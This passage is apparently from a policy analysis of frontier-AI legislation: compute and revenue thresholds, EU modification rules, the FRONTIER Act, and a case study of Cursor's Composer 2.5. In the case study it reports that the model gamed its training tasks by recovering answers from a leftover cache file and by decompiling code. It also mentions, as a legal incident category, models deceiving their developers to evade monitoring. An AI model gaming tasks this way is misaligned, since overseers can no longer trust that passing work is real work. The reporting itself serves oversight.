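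Users can also try many times. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, a thousand tries with K3 would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, roughly two millionths of its pre-training compute, and cost about $1,500 at Moonshot's launch price for output. This only helps someone who can recognize the successful attempt. An attacker can find out within seconds whether attack code works, whereas checking a biological procedure takes a laboratory and weeks of work. Inference compute therefore probably undermines the training-compute threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

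In a more dramatic hypothetical example from Ansari, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses repeated sampling or longer reasoning. Ansari also describes two trends that are easier to observe. Developers use software to give models tools and a lasting memory, and they compress models until they run on ordinary computers. Long chains of reasoning are also starting to require less computation. K3 uses a method that keeps a fixed-size memory of the text so far instead of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones. In an experimental Moonshot model from 2025, the method produced output up to six times faster on inputs of a million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

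None of the regimes Ansari examined attaches a duty to inference compute. Those regimes are the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, and an emerging British code of practice. The three state laws don't either, because their definition of a frontier model counts only the compute used for training and later modifications. They do address how models are used, for instance by requiring incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, but those duties fall only on developers that have already passed the training threshold.

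Narrow models can be dangerous even when they are very small. A model trained only on DNA sequences needs far fewer weights and far less data than one that has to learn law, French and programming. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations, less than a two-thousandth of the US threshold. Most such models are useful research tools, but the ability to design biological sequences can also help someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous. Biden's order accounted for this risk with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general one. Lowering the threshold in the state laws wouldn't bring these models in, because those laws apply only to general-purpose models. The EU's guidance would normally leave out a pure DNA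 model too, because such a model doesn't generate language, images or video.

Finally, a developer might deliberately keep a capable model below a threshold, a weakness that Ansari notes other researchers have already examined.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Critics of compute thresholds disagree about how much these failures matter. The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the harsher critic in Ansari's account. She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Other researchers in the same survey accept thresholds as practical if regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari agrees with them, calling compute a useful "pre-screen" that is insufficient on its own.

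The main advantage of a pre-screen is that it spares many developers any further work. A university group or start-up that fine-tunes a small model can see at once that it is far below 10^26 operations, without hiring a lawyer or testing anything. At least under a disclosure law, little harm is done if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, because its developer only has to write some reports that contain little of interest. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, but the remedy is to add a second way of catching such models, since dropping the threshold wouldn't help.

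Capability tests measure something much closer to danger than training compute does, but they are hard to use as a legal trigger. A developer can't run the final test until the model is trained, so a duty that depends on the result can't apply during training. Someone would also have to set the test conditions, which greatly affect the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K3 scores 43.5% without tools and 56% with them. A legal threshold of 50% would cover K3 only if the tester let it search the web and run code.

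Safeguards can also distort test results. When Moonshot tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on very long programming tasks, 35% of the tasks triggered a "fallback", and Moonshot warned that this may have lowered Fable's score. A test run with safeguards on measures them along with the model's underlying ability. This is reasonable for a closed model, whose safeguards stay in place, but would be misleading for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove them. It also matters who runs the tests. K3's model card reports dozens of benchmark results, mostly on coding, office work and vision, but *On Kimi K3* found no standard testing of biological risk for any of the open models.

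Counting users is even less practical before release, when a model doesn't have any. After release, a company that sells access can count its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model has no reliable way to know how many people are running copies. The number of users is a sensible measure of how many people a faulty or manipulative chatbot could harm, but a poor measure of the danger from weapons assistance, where a single user could be enough.

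Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise policymakers to decide what a policy is meant to achieve before choosing them. They list the number of users alongside compute as a possible measure, and they want governments to be able to update a threshold's value and to replace the measure when it stops working. This advice counts against relying on compute alone or indefinitely. California follows part of it by reviewing its definitions every year.

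The EU comes closer to using compute only as a filter. A provider can contest the systemic-risk label in the same notification that reports its model's compute, by submitting evidence that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities" or has them but poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold if the threshold wrongly leaves them out. It could apply the full duties to K3 based on the model's performance, even without knowing how many tokens Moonshot used.

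## Does the revenue test leave out small laboratories that matter?

A laboratory that passes the compute threshold can still avoid most of the disclosure duties if its annual revenue is $500 million or less. There may be no such laboratory yet.

Laboratories with less than $500 million in revenue could start training frontier models, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs much less than that. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs roughly $140 million, which a start-up can raise from investors before it has any customers.

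### How revenue got into the laws

The first California bill, SB 1047, had no revenue test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added the cost condition because, as compute got cheaper, the operations threshold alone would have covered many models besides the leading ones.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it used size as a stand-in for risk. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, but he wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that a law ignoring them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

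SB 53, the bill that followed, at first used compute alone. In July 2025 its author agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month. The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. But Anthropic had suggested a cutoff of either about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research and capital spending. California adopted only the revenue cutoff, so a company that spent heavily but sold little would be exempt.

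The July bill partly addressed this by requiring the Attorney General to send legislators a proposal if smaller developers became dangerous. He could not add those developers to the law himself, but from 2027 he could update the definition of a large developer by regulation, as long as it still applied to well-resourced companies at the frontier.

By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a later edition of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and replaced the Attorney General's rulemaking power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. They also created a lower tier so that developers with less revenue would still have a few basic duties.

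Some opponents of SB 53 wanted it to cover smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. These groups represent large technology companies, which had an obvious interest in having smaller companies share the burden. But they could quote Newsom's own expert study, in which Bommasani and colleagues called general thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". They warned that such thresholds could miss important small developers and cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

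New York made a similar change when it replaced its $100 million training-cost condition with California's revenue test. A rich laboratory with no customers would have met the training-cost condition but doesn't meet the revenue test.

### What revenue measures

The best argument for a revenue test is that it protects companies that can't easily pay for compliance. Suppose that writing a framework, testing for catastrophic risk and filing reports cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 20% for one with sales of $10 million.

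Revenue is a poor measure even of an AI start-up's ability to pay, because many live on investors' money. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank and no sales could pay the $2 million more easily than a software firm with $600 million in sales and thin margins.

Revenue is less closely tied to danger. Companies with large sales usually have many users, which matters for harms that grow with the number of users. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that smaller companies are also "less likely to develop powerful models". That is true of small companies in general, since most can't afford a large training run. But the revenue test only makes a difference for companies that have already passed 10^26 operations, and the argument is much less convincing for them.

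### Three laboratories

Safe Superintelligence shows how a well-funded laboratory could stay in the lower tier. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling anything. It announced at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

The company hasn't published how much compute it uses, so it may not be a frontier developer. If it is, the state laws would require it to disclose very little while it used its models only internally, because only large developers must report on the risks from internal use. It wouldn't be fined even for failing to report a safety incident.

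If SB 53 had applied throughout 2025, Anthropic would have been in the lower tier all year, because the law's revenue test uses the previous year's figure. Anthropic's sales were running at roughly $100 million a year at the start of 2024 and about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. If they grew at a steady percentage rate, its 2024 revenue was about $390 million. By August 2025 its sales were running at more than $5 billion a year, and it had released Claude Opus 4, which may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, but their revenue wouldn't have counted because neither controlled it.

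The affiliate rule can also cover a laboratory with small sales. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, its own sales were modest, but Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million. Under the state laws' definition, X would have counted as an affiliate, which would have made xAI a large frontier developer. This result is sensible for Grok 3, but less obviously so for the car company's laboratory mentioned earlier, which the rule would also cover.

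### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue test is a crude form of entity-based regulation, which applies to companies because of their own characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for this approach, but their sample clause uses spending instead of revenue. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

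One argument against using training compute as a threshold is that it is an imperfect proxy for danger and is becoming hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. States might decide differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

They also argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that a company failed to guard. Or a company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has this knowledge but few other skills. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. A law about the company's conduct can cover such cases, while one about the properties of each model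 might not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its services can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. They can approve a medicine as a product, since it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI services are closer to banking than to medicine, because a company keeps changing its models and has to keep defending them against new attacks.

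They argue that a spending trigger would also be easier to maintain, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A law that applied only once a developer found a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for one, and a spending trigger would avoid that.

Most of these arguments support rules about the whole company, but they don't show that every dangerous company spends heavily. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe leaving out smaller companies as a benefit, since it protects start-ups and saves regulators' limited time. Newsom and the California study describe it as a danger. They disagree about whether the most serious risks will first appear at the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, or wherever someone can build or copy a capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their case to the new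 risks of the most advanced systems and accept that other rules may have a place.

Spending, like compute, is a proxy that becomes less reliable as efficiency improves. A fixed $1 billion threshold would miss a growing number of capable developers unless legislators lowered it.

Opinion has nonetheless moved towards counting spending as well as revenue. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law should cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, told WIRED it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting a $500 million revenue threshold. WIRED countered that a handful arguably could, now that building a competitive model takes billions of dollars in capital.

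### The FRONTIER Act's two conditions

Congress is considering a bill that counts both revenue and spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Their first draft, released that June, instead used the states' test of $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years.

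The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation, and a company can't reduce the total by booking some of that spending as a long-term investment.

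Large developers would publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. Very large ones would also hire a government-licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are good enough.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for tying coverage to research investment and sparing smaller innovators. The $1 billion spending condition would spare small companies by itself. The $50 million revenue condition only adds an exemption for laboratories that have spent at least that much but have less than $50 million in revenue. Safe Superintelligence could therefore stay outside the upper tiers however much it spent, as long as its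 revenue remained below $50 million.

A laboratory with little or no sales might still meet the revenue condition, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". If the term includes interest, a laboratory with $3 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $120 million a year, enough to meet the condition within six months. The laboratory could argue that interest isn't revenue in the ordinary commercial sense, and courts would have to decide.

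The bill would count a fast-growing company as large sooner than the state laws do, because it adds up three years of revenue and checks the total every month. In the earlier example, a start-up's sales jump from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027. Suppose it sold nothing before 2026, its 2026 sales were spread evenly over the year, and it had already spent $1 billion on AI. It would pass $50 million in July 2026 and, if the act were in force, count as large on August 1. That is 17 months earlier than under the state laws.

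The bill also deals better with laboratories inside large groups. Because a group needs $1 billion of AI spending as well as revenue to be covered, a supermarket chain with one small research team would probably be exempt, while a technology group with a major AI program would be covered. But the definition of an affiliate is carelessly drafted. Each part refers to control "through an intermediary", so a lawyer could argue that a parent company that owns a laboratory directly isn't its affiliate.

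| Laboratory with a model above 10^26 operations | Large under the state laws? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Covered by Anthropic's 2026 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billions in funding, almost no sales | No | No, unless interest counts as revenue | Yes, if it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Sales rise from $100 million to $2 billion in a year | Only from the following January | Yes, within months, once it has spent $1 billion | Yes, once its AI revenue or research spending is high enough |
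| Small team in a large group | Yes, if the group's revenue exceeds $500 million | Only if the group has also spent $1 billion on AI in 36 months | Depends on AI revenue and research spending, not the group's other sales |

The bill would strengthen the lower tier by extending fines to small developers, whereas the state laws fine only large ones. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a release report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A small developer's release report might still contain little about danger, because the bill requires it to cover only risk assessments made under a framework, and small developers don't need a framework.

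The federal bill's sponsors want a single national standard in place of differing state rules. If the bill's thresholds replaced the states', some companies would have fewer duties than they do now. For example, a profitable laboratory with $600 million in annual sales and $700 million in AI spending over three years counts as large under the state laws but wouldn't under the bill.

### Thresholds that can only go up

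The bill lets an under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

This conflicts with the bill's instructions. The under secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers developers who present catastrophic risk and leaves out those who don't, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Efficiency gains like those reported for Kimi K3 are a reason to lower the compute threshold. But even if the under secretary recognized the problem, Congress would have to pass a new law to fix it.

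One reason for the restriction is that inflation and cheaper compute will bring more ordinary companies over fixed thresholds. Another is that an official who could lower the thresholds could extend regulation to start-ups without a vote. California's July 2025 draft addressed this second concern by keeping smaller developers out unless the legislature agreed, but it also required the Attorney General to tell legislators if those developers became dangerous and to propose a response. The FRONTIER Act's review covers only whether the thresholds should rise.

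Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gave the July version qualified approval in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill has made little visible progress since. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. Two months later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill from the summer's committee work had reached the House floor. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

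## Who must disclose when an open-weight model is modified or copied?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the people who modify and run the model soon know more about the later versions than the developer does. The US state laws still leave the disclosure duties mostly with the original developer. The EU makes a company that modifies a model responsible for its own changes, but only if it adds a great deal of training.

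### From release to a stranger's copy

Suppose a large American developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and puts the weights on a public hosting site. A software company downloads them, trains the model further so that it can find flaws in code, and uploads its version. Someone else then downloads the company's version and modifies it again on a rented computer.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, the state laws require it to publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, and it has the information to do so because it has tested the model. After release, it gets no record of what people do with their copies.

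The laws require a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, warned that this phrase might make the original developer responsible for changes made by strangers, including anonymous ones. That seems unlikely, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the new version, and here somebody else deploys it. For the same reason, perhaps nobody has to describe the new version.

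The hosting site can see which accounts upload modified versions, how often people download each one, and what the uploaders write about them. It has no duty under the state laws because, as CSIS notes, California and New York put obligations only on model developers. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, likewise treats the developer who uploads a model, not the owner of the repository, as its provider. A cloud company that runs open models for customers can see more than a download site because the customers' requests pass through its machines, but running someone else's model doesn't make it a developer.

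One passage of New York's registration rule is loosely drafted on this point. Under the amended RAISE Act, "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a required filing can face a penalty of $1,000 a day (New York State Senate, 2026). Only large frontier developers have to file, so someone who only hosts a model probably wouldn't face the penalty.

The software company knows what data it added and how the model performed afterwards. Whether it must disclose any of this depends on whose compute counts under the laws.

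Only the person who made the last version knows what it is for, and that person has no duty to disclose it. California lets any member of the public report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services, so a worried user or a hosting company could volunteer information. The office must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### Incidents and security after release

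California and New York recognize four kinds of critical safety incident, and two of them make little sense for a copy that the developer doesn't control. One is unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of the model's weights that leads to death or injury. An open license authorizes access and modification in advance. The other is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring. The developer doesn't monitor a copy that someone else runs, and the definition doesn't cover a model that deceives the person running it.

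The remaining two kinds of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone, can involve a copy. But a developer only has to report what it finds out. California gives it 15 days from discovering an incident, and New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The developer might first hear of an attack on the news and have no way to tell whether the attacker used its model. It could also argue that a heavily altered copy is no longer one of "its frontier models", which are the only ones it must report on.

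Of the four kinds of incident, only deception is reportable before anyone suffers harm. For copies outside the developer's control, the state can therefore expect to hear only about damage already done. A draft of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, was more explicit about this limit. According to the California Legislature's summary, developers would have had to report incidents with derivative models only if those models were in their "custody, control, or possession".

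The security duty largely ends at release because it covers only "unreleased" weights. Weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft. The risk assessment before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't later withdraw the weights or stop other people from removing the safeguards.

EU law requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, and to maintain cybersecurity over that period "if appropriate". An open-weight developer could keep testing its own copy and follow public reports about others, but it wouldn't see private use of those other copies.

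### Whose compute counts?

The state laws leave it unclear whether the software company in the example becomes a frontier developer. The compute total under these laws includes the "original training run" and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the company adds 10^24 operations to a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, its total is 1% of the threshold if only its own compute counts, or about twice the threshold if the first developer's compute counts too.

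The argument for inheritance rests on the phrase "a preceding foundation model", which isn't limited to the company's own earlier models. A commenter on *More on SB 53* made this point, asking why the original training run shouldn't count toward a fine-tuner's compute total. Two summaries seem to support the commenter, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* both describe the total as original training plus later modifications. But neither mentions a second company, and both descriptions would also fit a developer that updates its own model.

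The argument against inheritance rests on the definition of a frontier developer in AGORA's copy of SB 53. The definition covers a person who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The software company used only 10^24 operations. *More on SB 53* accepts this argument and concludes that companies have no duties when they fine-tune someone else's model.

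Counting only the company's own compute is the better interpretation. If the original developer's compute also counted, a student who fine-tuned a frontier model on a single computer would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a report before sharing the result. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But oddly, under this interpretation the company's version is still a frontier model, with total compute above 10^26 operations, even though the company isn't a frontier developer.

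It also gives large companies a way to avoid the law. As *More on SB 53* points out, a business with more than $500 million in revenue can license a frontier model and customize it without becoming a large frontier developer. This wouldn't help a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model. Such a company must publish a report for each new frontier model it deploys, which seems to include a modified version of a competitor's model.

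New York copied California's wording, so its law has the same ambiguity. The state's new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to carry out the act, and could use them to specify whose compute counts.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes the use of more than a third of the compute that went into the original as an indication of such a change. For the model in the example, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and the software company's 10^24 is far below that.

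A modifier that meets the threshold must document only its own changes, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one normally counts as one too, and the modifier takes on the full duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. For modifications below the threshold, the original provider's risk assessment may be the only one.

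The Commission chose a relative threshold so that small and large models would be treated equally. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. By the earlier rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and training the same weights on d further tokens takes 6Nd. The ratio of the second to the first is d/D, so the modifier becomes a provider once it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

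For a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold is more than 5 trillion. A company that added ten billion tokens of specialist text would reach about one five-hundredth of that, even if the text gave the model a dangerous skill. The European Commission could still decide that the change in risk was significant, because the threshold is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifically when they pass one third. The FAQ also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

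Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute was used to train the original. If they can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff for their modification at a third of the relevant legal threshold (3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other). A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make companies that build on its model more likely to become providers.

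Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also don't specify whether a company's successive modifications are added together when applying the threshold of one third of the original compute. A company that made three separate modifications, each using 20% of the original compute, wouldn't know whether it had passed the threshold.

The Commission settles the question that the state laws leave open. When a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts towards the new model's total. In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count, but the compute used to generate the student's private training data does.

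Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion active weights took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It generates five trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a student model with 30 billion weights. Generating the text takes about 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations, and training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23. The student's total is 2.9 × 10^24, well under the systemic-risk threshold. The state laws probably don't count the teacher's training either, because a student trained from scratch isn't a modification of the teacher.

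### Two clauses that disappeared

American legislators had twice tried to cover derivative models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill made fine-tuners responsible for fine-tunes that cost $10 million or more and left the original developer responsible for cheaper ones. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill gave the threshold as 3 × 10^25 operations. Under an earlier amendment, which Mowshowitz discussed in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a model stopped counting as a derivative once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's compute, a rule close to the EU's later approach.

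Newsom's veto of SB 1047 ended these provisions, though his objection to using size as a stand-in for risk wasn't aimed at them. SB 53 probably omitted them because they were less necessary there. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek damages from a developer that failed to take reasonable care, so it had to specify who was responsible for a modified model. SB 53 relies on reporting and imposes no downstream liability, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

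New York's legislature tried to cover distillation in the bill it passed in 2025, which counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. But according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, the act applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that had spent only $6 million, on one distilled model, would have been exempt.

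New York's RAISE Act lost its distillation clause when Governor Kathy Hochul had much of the act replaced. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened either to substitute California's law for the whole text or to veto it. Her signing memorandum criticized the bill in general for "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The compromise adopted California's definition of a frontier model, which had no distillation clause.

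### Cursor's Composer 2.5

Composer 2, a coding model from the AI software company Cursor, is a real test case for these rules. Cursor announced it in March 2026 and described it as "in-house". Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that within a day, a developer found an identifier in the model's responses that named Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Even Moonshot had to examine the product from outside to confirm its origin. Its head of pretraining wrote that the company had tested Composer 2 and recognized its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces.

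Moonshot soon congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said Cursor had used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for training and use, under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then described how Cursor had trained K2.5 further on a large dataset, mostly of code, and used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated that the next version started from the same K2.5 weights.

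Cursor's Lee Robinson said in March that only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model. Digital Applied applies that split to Composer 2.5 as well, but Cursor has since put its own share of the newer model at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a company chart that divides the remaining 15% equally between the original Kimi K2 and Moonshot's further work on K2.5.

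These shares give a rough estimate of the total. K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the earlier estimate. If that is 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took 3 × 10^24 / 0.075 = 4 × 10^25 operations, of which Moonshot's part is 6 × 10^24 and Cursor's is 3.4 × 10^25. In an outside estimate, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026) compares Cursor's budget to training 200 billion active weights on 56 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.7 × 10^25.

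The true number of operations may be lower than either estimate. By the 6ND formula, 3.4 × 10^25 operations would be enough for Cursor to train K2.5 on about 177 trillion tokens, more than eleven times what Moonshot used for K2. Cursor may have measured compute in chip time. If so, the estimates could be too high, because reinforcement learning spends much of that time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training.

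| Rule | Test | Estimate for Composer 2.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, counting only Cursor's compute | More than 10^26 operations | 3.4 × 10^25 | No duties |
| State laws, counting inherited compute | More than 10^26 operations | 4 × 10^25 | No duties |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning clause (never law) | Base model above 10^26, then a large fine-tune | Base of 6 × 10^24 | No duties |
| RAISE's distillation clause (dropped) | Distilled from a model above 10^26 | Base of 6 × 10^24, trained further | No duties |
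| EU one-third rule | Added compute above 2 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Cursor is a provider |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | Total above 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | EU presumes systemic risk |

None of the American rules, including the two that legislators dropped, would apply to Composer 2.5, because K2.5 was too small to count as a frontier model. Under the EU's rules, Cursor would be a provider as long as it offers Composer 2.5 to European users. These results don't depend much on the estimate of Cursor's share. If that estimate were ten times too high, Cursor's share would still be above one third of K2.5's compute. The total would fall below the systemic-risk threshold only if the estimate were more than eight times too high.

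Cursor could contest its status in the EU. It describes Composer as a model specialized for programming, so it might argue that Composer 2.5 isn't general enough to be a general-purpose model. It could also argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but that would be harder because The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 matches Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two coding benchmarks.

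By adding so much training, Cursor learned things about the model that Moonshot couldn't have known. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2.5 found ways to cheat on its tasks. In one task, Cursor had deleted a function and asked the model to rebuild it. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the answer. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor detected these cases with its own monitoring tools and published them voluntarily. Composer 2.5 is also available only through Cursor, so the company can observe how it is used, while Moonshot can't observe the use of private copies of K2.5.

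The only American rule that might have made Cursor name the base model was Moonshot's private license. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K2 license required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users to display the model's name prominently. Digital Applied reports a similar term for K2.5 and thinks Cursor almost certainly passed the revenue limit. Robinson said Cursor was complying through its hosting partner's terms.

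The license can also affect the original developer's duties in the EU. The Commission accepts that a license can require users to credit the developer and still qualify for the open-source exemption, so K2's might qualify. K3's probably doesn't, because it requires large businesses that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot first.

Cursor's next large model may exceed the state threshold without any inherited compute. The company said in May that it was training the model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the total would be about 4 × 10^26 operations. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, so SpaceX's revenue would count in deciding whether Cursor was a large developer.

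### Knowledge, control and the federal exemption

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter defending open-weight AI. They argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and can improve security. They asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Some signers have a commercial interest in open-weight models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that run them.

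*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes the letter and proposes choosing the measures so that each party's duties match what it knows and controls. Slater argues that many bills instead assume a single company makes a product and controls everything that happens to it afterwards. He doesn't want a general exemption for open developers.

His example is a California law from 2025 that requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple or Microsoft could do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for code they had merely contributed. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the bill to cover finished consumer products instead of components. They also excluded anyone who distributes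 an operating system under a license that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The age law is an imperfect precedent for AI. Legislators could exempt Linux volunteers because companies elsewhere in the system could still check ages. When somebody runs an altered model on a private computer, there may be no such company. Slater's principle is more useful than the exemption itself. Under that principle, the original developer would disclose what it learned before release, and a company like Cursor would disclose what it learned from further training. The principle could also support some duties for hosts. The state laws require only the original developer's disclosure.

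Federal policy has moved away from this principle. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that the Trump administration's new guidelines for overseeing frontier model safety exempt open-weight models from US companies. The review is voluntary, so the exemption removes no legal duty, but it applies when the developer knows the most about the model and can still withhold the weights. The White House had no plans to release the framework, so outsiders can't check whether an American company that modifies a Chinese model and publishes the result would also be exempt.

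## Do the laws reach developers in China and other countries?

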